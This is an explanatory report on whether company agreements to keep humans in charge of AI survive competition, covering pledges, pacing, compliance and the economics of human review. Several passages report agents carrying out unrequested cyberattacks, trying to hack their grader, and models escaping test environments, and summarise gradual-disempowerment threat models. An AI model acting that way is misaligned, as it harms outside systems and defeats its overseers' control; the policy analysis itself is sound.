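# Whether industry agreements to keep humans in charge of AI can survive competition

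## What an agreement to keep humans in charge restricts

Agreements to keep humans in charge of artificial intelligence (AI) are promises by companies, professions or standards bodies to limit what AI systems may decide, set rules for how people check them, or limit how fast developers improve them. Researchers and executives disagree about whether these promises can survive competition between the companies that make them. Some writers argue that competition will push firms to hand decisions to AI whatever their managers intend, because a firm that keeps people in charge is slower and has higher costs than its rivals, and eventually loses its business to them.

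### The argument from competition

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, describes a company gradually handing control to AI systems. The company first gives them routine work, and its staff check the output carefully. After months or years without a correction, it drops the checks to save effort. It then sets vaguer goals and gives the systems access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist these changes lose out to those that adopt them. Hendrycks calls the story speculative but bases it on the general argument that natural selection acts on any population whose members vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates, and that AI systems are likely to meet all these conditions. Hendrycks says unprecedented global and economic coordination could prevent this outcome.

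Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming that AI systems seek power. They expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource use, which would put companies with strict human oversight at a significant disadvantage. A company can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Firms that expect to automate a task also stop investing in people who can do it, which makes the automation more likely. Kulveit and colleagues don't count on politics to correct the trend, since firms that profit from replacing people can spend their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion.

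Both arguments are forecasts based on incentives. Hendrycks's historical evidence concerns how developers build AI. They moved from programs with explicit rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that perform better but are harder to inspect. Developers did give up a safety property for performance, but this does not show how much a bank or a hospital loses by having a person approve each decision. That loss probably differs a great deal between industries. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such accounts, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, also assume uninterrupted technological progress. If developers can slow that progress, the pressure to delegate should grow more slowly too.

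Competition may sometimes reward restraint too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as the main example. When new employees chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Amodei concedes that the race to the bottom is also real, and that a company improves its rivals' practices most when it leads the field, which also speeds the field up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects that rivals then copy the leader's speed along with its safety practices. So far, the evidence for a race to the top is one executive's account of hiring at Anthropic. It applies mostly to practices that job applicants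 notice and care about, and few applicants are likely to choose an employer based on who approves its routine decisions.

### Human authority

A firm can use AI heavily without giving it the final say. Human authority is the power of identified people to approve, refuse, reverse or stop what an AI system does. Suppose a lender uses AI to process applications for small-business loans. At first the AI summarizes each application and a loan officer decides. Later the AI also recommends an answer, which the officer can overrule. Eventually the AI decides, the money goes out, and the officer sees a monthly report. The lender might use the same model throughout, with the same accuracy, but by the end no identified person can refuse a loan before the lender pays it.

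The change can be gradual. An officer who accepts all four hundred recommendations in a shift can still refuse one, but the AI in effect decides. This is nominal oversight, in which a person formally approves AI decisions but does not in practice judge them. It occurs in the middle of Hendrycks's story, when the checks have stopped turning up errors but the company has not yet abolished them.

Humans can stay in charge even when much of the work is automated. The lender could let its AI approve loans below a certain sum and leave refusals and larger loans to officers, as long as a named manager can halt the system and reopen past decisions. An agreement therefore has to specify which decisions it covers, who has power over them, and what that power includes, because a promise of "human oversight" doesn't specify any of these.

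### Four instruments

The lender could tie its hands in several ways, which differ mainly in who has to keep the promise and who can withdraw it.

A unilateral commitment is a promise one firm makes without an agreement with its rivals. The lender might announce that an officer will review every refusal. It can start tomorrow and drop the policy just as quickly. In September 2026, Amodei made such a commitment for Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that the company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same.

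Joint restraint is an agreement between competitors not to do something each could do alone. Here the lender and its main rivals would agree not to let AI refuse a loan by itself. Each firm loses less by complying because its rivals are restricted too. Joint restraint can be hard to distinguish from a series of similar unilateral commitments. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports on a suit that paying subscribers to the four companies' chatbots filed on September 18, 2026. The plaintiffs contend that the companies made an illegal deal to slow AI development, and did so largely in public, when three other AI leaders endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared.

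A professional duty binds a person instead of a firm. If loan officers belonged to a licensed profession, as doctors do, its rules could forbid members to sign a decision without examining the file, whatever their employer preferred. An employer could get around the rule by no longer asking for signatures. Such a duty therefore protects human authority only where a law, a court or a customer requires a member's signature.

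A technical standard is a written specification for a product or process. One for lending software might require a log of who approved each loan, a control that stops the system, and a lock on payments until an officer has approved them. The standard takes effect when the lender adopts it, or when an insurer, buyer or regulator demands it. It can give the officer a way to stop the system, but whether the officer dares to use it depends on the employer.

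### Process, authority and pace

Each of these instruments can restrict different things. Many promises concern process, meaning the tests, audits and disclosures that surround an AI system. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the signatories agreed to internal controls, checks on those controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. The lender could do all of this and still let its AI decide every loan.

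Restrictions on authority determine who makes a decision. They include requirements that a person approve an action beforehand or be able to shut a system down, and lists of decisions that AI may not make at all. For the lender, a rule that only an officer may refuse an application is a restriction on authority, while an annual audit of the refusals is a restriction on process.

Pacing is the deliberate slowing of the rate at which developers improve AI capabilities. It applies most naturally to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. As Amodei uses the term, companies would continue training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Altman likewise expects progress to remain rapid but slower than it could be, because safety measures such as monitoring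 have significant costs.

The categories overlap. A long test before release is a process rule that also slows development. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise about pace. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, restricts pace but could also preserve some human authority over how those successors turn out.

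Pacing alone does not limit what AI may decide. A developer could spend an extra year on a model, and a lender could then let that model make the final decision on every loan. Pacing is still the leading real test of joint restraint, because AI developers and their staff have said openly that no company can easily do it alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on September 12. Any of the labs could have slowed down at any time, but Huamani and Chan explain that the labs'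 proposals depended on collaboration because the companies compete to build stronger models, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the White House did not want to lose the country's lead over China.

Pace also affects whether people can use the authority they have. Amodei worries that AI systems that build better AI systems could outpace their developers' ability to understand and control them. A manager may hold a veto over such a system without knowing when to use it.

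Whether agreements to pace AI development hold will only partly indicate whether agreements to keep humans in charge can. A handful of companies train frontier models, while an agreement among lenders would need far more members, which makes it harder to arrange and monitor. But developers are probably more tempted to cheat, because a developer that breaks a pacing agreement may gain a lead that helps it build the next model even faster, while a lender that breaks its promise gains some customers.

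### Defection and free riding

Suppose five lenders agree that an officer will read every application before the applicant gets an answer, so answers take two days. One of them secretly lets its AI answer within a minute and keeps the officers' names on the letters. Applicants in a hurry move to that lender. This is defection, which means breaking an agreement, openly or secretly, while others keep it. The defector still benefits from what the agreement produces for the whole trade, such as borrowers' confidence and legislators' patience. Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from other people's restraint without exercising the same restraint. A sixth lender that never joined can also free ride, without breaking a promise.

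Hendrycks illustrates the same problem with fishing. Every fisher may know that the stock is about to collapse, but one boat's catch makes little difference, so each keeps fishing. The comparison fits a trade with thousands of lenders better than frontier AI. With only a few developers, a single breach could undo most of the safety the agreement was meant to provide, and the company that committed it would face the resulting danger along with everyone else. That gives a developer some reason to keep to the agreement, though perhaps not enough if it believes its rivals are about to break it.

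A lender that merely suspects a competitor has already switched to automatic decisions may switch too, to avoid being last, even if it would have preferred the agreement to hold. Economists analyze such choices as a repeated game, in which a firm weighs the profit from one breach against the profit it loses once its rivals respond.

### What an agreement needs in order to last

An agreement has to meet six conditions to withstand these pressures. The first is that others can observe whether its terms are kept. An evaluator can check a promise to wait sixty days between the end of training and release, but not a promise to take "adequate time" over a model. The lender's equivalent would be a rule that a named officer opens each file and records a reason. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that until companies settle and publish their measures, independent auditing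 remains a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move.

A firm must also stand to lose more from a breach than it would gain. The people who draft an agreement can increase the loss or reduce the gain. Amodei argues that slowing AI progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and ranks a full pause as the hardest thing for governments to agree on. A mild limit reduces the gain from cheating, but it also provides less extra time.

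The consequences of a breach matter only if someone detects it soon enough to respond. Embedded evaluators are meant to help with this. Under Amodei's plan, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, somewhat like the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Some critics doubt that embedded evaluators would be independent.

An agreement also needs penalties for the violations it detects. Rivals can punish a company that breaks its promises by abandoning their own, but that ends the restraint they wanted to protect. Governments have other ways to enforce restraint. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests holding AI companies responsible for the risks their technology poses and restricting the electricity and water that their data centers use.

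Enough firms must join that those outside cannot take over the business members give up. An agreement on the pace of AI development would eventually have to include developers in China, and Wachter considers coordination on that scale "highly unrealistic". Aidan Gomez, who co-founded and runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, also raises a political objection to narrow membership, complaining that a few powerful labs in one country would set the limits on how fast the technology advances.

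Finally, the agreement must be legal. The subscribers who sued in September accept that each company may slow down on its own, and object only to the companies agreeing to do so. If courts take the same view, a company that slows down may have to bear the full commercial disadvantage, because it would need some form of legal permission to agree with its rivals that they slow down too. Amodei has asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies or at least enable them. Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption, a statute that places specified conduct outside competition law, before it works on safety. Gomez opposes any waiver because it would let a small group of companies with shared commercial interests write the rules for everyone else.

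## What AI companies have promised and how far they have kept it

AI companies have made joint safety promises since 2023, and many more individually. Most concern process. Hardly any require a person to make a particular decision, and only individual companies have made promises of that kind.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies made the first joint commitments at the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine others, including Apple and Nvidia, had joined by July 2024. The eight commitments were voluntary. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test new models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments and one another, and guard their unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. They also promised to encourage outsiders to report flaws,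 help the public recognize AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on the abilities and limits of every significant new model. The last two commitments were to study AI's social risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those available in mid-2023, and the companies intended to follow them until regulation covered the same subjects. No one was responsible for checking whether the companies complied. A company that broke a commitment risked embarrassment and, in theory, a case from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can treat a false public promise as deception of consumers. None of the eight commitments limited which decisions customers could leave to a model.

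In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level of risk the company considered intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. If a company could not keep a model below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

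This conditional promise to stop is the strongest term in any of the joint pledges, but the Seoul text contains no penalty for breaking it. Each company also sets its own thresholds and tests its own models, so a rival or a government would have difficulty showing that a model had crossed one. Signatories had to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks, which lets them answer that outsiders don't.

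Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It supports safety research and publishes technical guidance. In March 2025 its members also agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum does not restrict what members build or how much authority they give their AI systems. Its members run it, so any judgment on one company's conduct would come from that company's competitors. It is still the closest thing frontier developers have to a standing organization that could manage a joint restraint.

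### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Six companies signed the Accord on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The Accord's title is misleading. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed earlier agreements in 2023 and 2024, did not sign this one.

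The Accord arranges its controls and audits in four layers. According to Mascellino, the first layer monitors a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) during training and deployment, and covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. It should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor then each assess whether the controls work. An independent board committee receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

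The rule on hacking comes closest to limiting AI authority, because a model that breaks into a computer system has done something no person approved. But the rule applies only to access the company did not intend. A company that deliberately gives a model control of its payroll or its power plants can comply with all four layers. The Accord also does not limit the pace of development, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

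The government announced no way of enforcing the Accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but left out the FTC, which is best placed to pursue a company for breaking a promise.

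The original text also had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The remaining commitment is softer, in that the companies "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by the same January date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

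These dates make the Accord easier to check than the 2023 pledge, because an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the deadline for hiring them falls a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably use. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor had examined any of its models.

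### Promises about what AI may decide

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's article that month, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the code would require Microsoft's models to put human control ahead of capability, autonomy and completing a task. The models would also have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027. The code binds only Microsoft, which can weaken it without anyone else's agreement, and a breach would bring only the consequences that customers and employees chose to impose.

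This code does more to protect people's power to stop an AI system than their power to approve its decisions beforehand. Even a model that follows the code perfectly may therefore hold a great deal of authority. For example, it could approve every loan at a bank until somebody shuts it down.

Some developers require human review in their terms for customers. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, employment, housing and medicine without human review. Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified professional to review certain outputs in fields such as law, health care and insurance before anyone relies on them. Unlike the joint pledges, these terms apply to the banks and hospitals where people make the decisions. But a developer that cuts off a customer for breaking them loses revenue, and the customer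 may be able to move to a rival or run an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone operate it without the developer's consent. The terms also require only a review, so a nominal one may satisfy them.

In February 2026, Anthropic defended a limit on AI authority in a dispute with the US Department of Defense. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while the company insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to give way, arguing that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person. The administration then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within about a day, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department, saying that it preserved similar limits. The episode shows that a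 company can keep such a promise when a large customer objects and a competitor is ready to take the work. It is weaker evidence about ordinary commercial decisions, where there is no public confrontation and refusing does little for a company's reputation. Amodei's argument from reliability would also weaken as models improve.

### The agreement to slow down

Companies had pledged almost nothing about the pace of AI development until September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought earlier proposals for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Two developments changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI systems had been helping to build their successors faster. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a swarm of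 AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading their performance. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, companies accept embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself only to this step, though it asked governments to require the same of its rivals. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China's.

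Chen (2026) notes in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk endorsed the call. The call was loosely defined, so two companies could both promise "adequate time" for safety work while planning very different release dates. The endorsements led to the subscribers' lawsuit, but they included little that the companies could hold one another to.

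Seventeen days later the same four companies signed the Accord, which deals with controls and audits. Amodei told reporters afterwards that ways of addressing the risks were "still under discussion", according to Duball. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the developers as "moving together as one". The companies had found it easier to agree on how to examine their models than on slowing their development. One would expect this if slowing down requires a greater sacrifice, though legal worries and the administration's opposition to new AI rules may also explain some of the difference.

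On November 30, Anthropic went further on its own. In his second essay, Amodei reported that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, so it had at least started to keep its September promise. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller research projects continued. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei presented these measures as first steps towards the principles he wants in legislation.

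### What the delay achieved

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of these measures the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the length of the delay. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

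The estimate comes from a computer model of AI development, in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research and so help build their successors faster. The forecasters compare when AI reaches certain milestones with and without a given policy. Their assumptions are uncertain, so each comparison produces a wide range of possible delays, and the published figure is the median.

Much of the explanation is probably that Anthropic delayed one stage of the work and let the rest continue. Researchers can use the six weeks to improve their methods, then apply those improvements when pretraining starts. Lifland describes the measure as a delay "while not stopping R&D".

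The 14-day wait is more effective in the model because it interrupts the feedback between one generation of AI and the next. If developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The forecasters estimate that a wait of that length would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. They generously assume that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement.

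| Measure | Assumption | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before a model does capabilities research | Kept throughout rapid self-improvement | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automated white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait | Begins January 2027, covers every improvement | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |

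No one can test these figures against events, because no one will see how the same months would have gone without the delay. The comparison between the measures is more informative than the exact numbers because it depends less on when the forecasters expect each milestone. It suggests that a promise to postpone a single training run hurts a company more than it slows the field, and that a rule about how companies use new models can achieve more in less time.

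Anthropic's delay falls far short of what Amodei hoped for in September, when he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that even this would be enough. His group thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, more than the United States' lead over China allows, so the country should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. The two sides disagree mainly about how long alignment will take to solve. An agreement among a few American companies might provide most of the time needed if a year or two is enough, but would at best prepare for a much larger agreement if alignment takes a decade.

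### Scores against the 2023 commitments

The best systematic evidence on compliance covers the oldest pledge, the eight voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent.

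The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. This is a serious gap because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. But the rubric counts public evidence, and a company may protect its weights well while saying little about how, partly to avoid helping thieves. The scores therefore measure the compliance an outsider could confirm, and actual compliance could be higher.

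That limitation is a problem for an agreement between rivals, because a firm could learn almost nothing about how well most of its competitors secure their model weights. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form others can verify. The Accord's auditors could supply some of this information if the companies let them publish it.

An average score also combines failures that need different remedies. A company may break a clear promise, change a promise to avoid breaking it, or make a promise too vague to forbid what it later does.

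### Broken promises

Clear breaches are fairly rare, largely because few promises include a number or a date. OpenAI made one that did in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to "superalignment", research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the superalignment team had never received close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team. OpenAI had made the promise unilaterally, and nobody outside could see how it allocated its computers, so the breach came to light only when people who knew about it spoke to a reporter.

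Musk's xAI signed the Seoul commitments, then published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed the May deadline, as the watchdog group the Midas Project pointed out, and published the finished framework in August. In the meantime, it released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report.

Other signatories did not publish a framework in time for the Paris summit. By March 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had found published frontier safety policies from twelve of the twenty companies that had by then accepted the Seoul commitments. The other eight broke the simplest term of the pledge, as anyone could check on their websites, and faced no formal consequences.

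### Promises revised under competition

Companies have more often rewritten their promises, and several have cited competition as a reason. The most explicit example is the matching clause, which lets a firm relax its promise if a rival does not keep a similar one. In April 2025, OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises to first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

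OpenAI reasons that once another company has released a dangerous system, the danger already exists and OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce it. This argument is sensible for one company but works badly if every company adopts it. One careless release could give every other developer a reason to loosen its rules, and each would add a small risk that looks unimportant beside what the others have done. OpenAI's conditions slow that process, but OpenAI decides whether they are met.

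Other companies had written similar terms. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Under its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind might adopt some measures only if others in the field did too.

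Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The third version no longer made this a firm rule. It separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry, and added regular public risk reports and a published plan of safety goals. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing rapidly.

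In February, Anthropic gave up a conditional promise to stop, and in November it voluntarily delayed a training run. The delay shows that a firm may hold back without having promised to. But a written rule is more useful to rivals than a voluntary act, because they can see from it what the firm will do next time. The delay is only one example, and Anthropic's managers will decide whether to do the same again.

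Google's revision affected human authority more directly. In 2018, after employees protested its work on a military drone project, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed its list of forbidden uses in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition for AI leadership and said democracies should lead, with companies and governments working together on national security. The new principles instead promise "appropriate human oversight". This permits many arrangements, including some with very little human judgment, whereas the ban on building weapons had kept Google's AI out of decisions to use force altogether.

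These companies announced their revisions openly, so rivals can adjust and critics can object. But if a company can rewrite a promise whenever keeping it hurts its business, the promise offers little protection in the very situation people wanted it for. Requiring companies to give several months' notice before weakening any term would help by giving rivals, customers and governments time to respond first.

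### Promises too vague to break

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model, a short document called a model card, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. That August, sixty British members of parliament accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments, while Google maintained that it was meeting its public commitments. Both positions are arguable because the Seoul signatories promised transparency about their safety measures without agreeing on a deadline, and the 2023 pledge required reports on "significant" public releases without specifying whether that included experimental versions available to thousands of people.

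OpenAI used a different definition of "frontier model" when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report of its own. A spokesperson said the model was not a frontier model and so did not need one. GPT-4.1 was not the company's most capable system, so that may be right in terms of risk. But the developer decides which of its products count as frontier models, and it saves time by excluding one.

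The testing incidents of 2026 raise the same problem with higher stakes. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. According to Duball, the New York Times found that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to test its models and invest in cybersecurity, and it did both, but the pledge set no security standard for tests and gave employees no power to stop a test they thought unsafe.

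## What a firm gains or loses by giving AI more authority than its rivals do

A firm can easily keep a promise to leave people in charge of AI when it would gain little by breaking it. The gain is often smaller than it looks, because a firm can save a great deal by using AI and still having a person approve the results.

### Using AI and removing approval

Suppose a loan officer costs a lender $60 an hour and takes three hours to assess an application, for a total of $180. An AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, does the same assessment in 10 minutes for $1 of computing. An officer then spends 30 minutes reviewing the result, which costs $30. This reduces the cost per application to $31, a saving of $149. Dropping the review would save another $30. In this invented case, a lender that has a person approve every loan still gets 83 percent of the possible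 saving.

Some evidence suggests that AI can save time and money with people still involved. In 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test that compares AI models with experienced professionals on tasks from their occupations. The economics podcast Justified Posteriors reports that using GPT-5 in a collaborative workflow improved speed by 39 percent and cost by 63 percent. Current models would probably save more.

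Once every lender uses agents, competition lowers fees and borrowers keep most of the $149. A lender that still reviews every application then competes with rivals that spend $1 per application instead of $31 and answer in 10 minutes instead of 40. It also has more trouble growing, because an agent finishes six applications an hour and an officer reviews two, so the lender needs three officers for each agent.

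### When review pays for itself

These figures leave out the cost of mistakes. Let *p* be the share of the agent's decisions that contain a costly error, and *L* the lender's loss from each error that gets through. A reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of the errors, at a cost of *W* per review. Without review, the lender loses *pL* per application on average. With review, it loses *p*(1 − *c*)*L* and pays *W*. Review therefore pays for itself when

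*p* × *c* × *L* > *W*

Review therefore saves money only if the error rate exceeds *W*/(*cL*), or equivalently if the loss per error exceeds *W*/(*pc*). If the officer catches 60 percent of errors and each uncaught error costs $1,000, a $30 review saves money when more than 5 percent of the agent's decisions are wrong. At an error rate of 2 percent, an application costs the lender $39 with review and $21 without it, including losses from errors, so dropping review saves $18. At 10 percent, dropping review would cost the lender an extra $30 per application.

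Delay raises the error rate above which review is worth its cost. If one applicant in a hundred leaves because of the extra half hour, and each would have brought in $1,000 in profit, review costs another $10 per application and is worth it only if the error rate is above 6.7 percent.

As AI improves, errors become rarer and each review prevents less damage. If the error rate halves, an error must cost twice as much to justify the review. But firms can make reviews cheaper, for instance by having the agent show the officer the few figures its decision depends on. The table compares the full review with a five-minute check that costs $5 and catches half as many errors.

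| Agent's error rate | Loss per error at which a $30 review pays (catches 60%) | Loss per error at which a $5 check pays (catches 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 | $167 |
| 2% | $2,500 | $833 |
| 1% | $5,000 | $1,667 |
| 0.1% | $50,000 | $16,667 |

The short check misses more errors, but it is worth doing even when the loss per error is only a third of what would justify the longer review. An agreement that prescribes how long a review takes, or demands the same review for every decision, therefore gives firms more temptation to break it than necessary. The loss per error can also rise as agents improve, because firms give better agents larger tasks. An agent that manages a whole loan portfolio can lose far more in one mistake than an agent that assesses one application.

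A reviewer can also do harm by overruling good decisions. Suppose the agent is wrong 1 percent of the time and each error costs $5,000, so that the $30 review just breaks even. If the reviewer also reverses one correct decision in a hundred, at a cost of $1,000 each, the review loses about $10 per application. This problem grows as AI improves, because a larger share of the decisions under review are already correct.

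AI models are getting faster and cheaper as well as more accurate. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes. Failures therefore fell by a fifth, while the time per task fell by nearly half. A half-hour human review of each task would take up 29 percent of the total time with the older model and 43 percent with the newer one. Firms may therefore start to resent the delay well before errors are rare enough to justify removing the reviewer.

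The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 each year. This hardly matters for the lender, since computing is only $1 of the $31 cost. But in a longer task, where the agent and the reviewer each cost $30, the reviewer's share of the cost would rise at that rate from half to 93 percent within a year.

### Whether people improve the result

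The formula assumes that reviewers help on balance, but experimental results are mixed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

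People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what a rule on human approval would require.

The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a g of −0.54. One set of experiments in the sample used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent and the two together 69 percent, so giving people the final say added four errors per hundred reviews. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI alone was also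 right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, as models improve, there will be more decisions that AI makes better alone than with a person.

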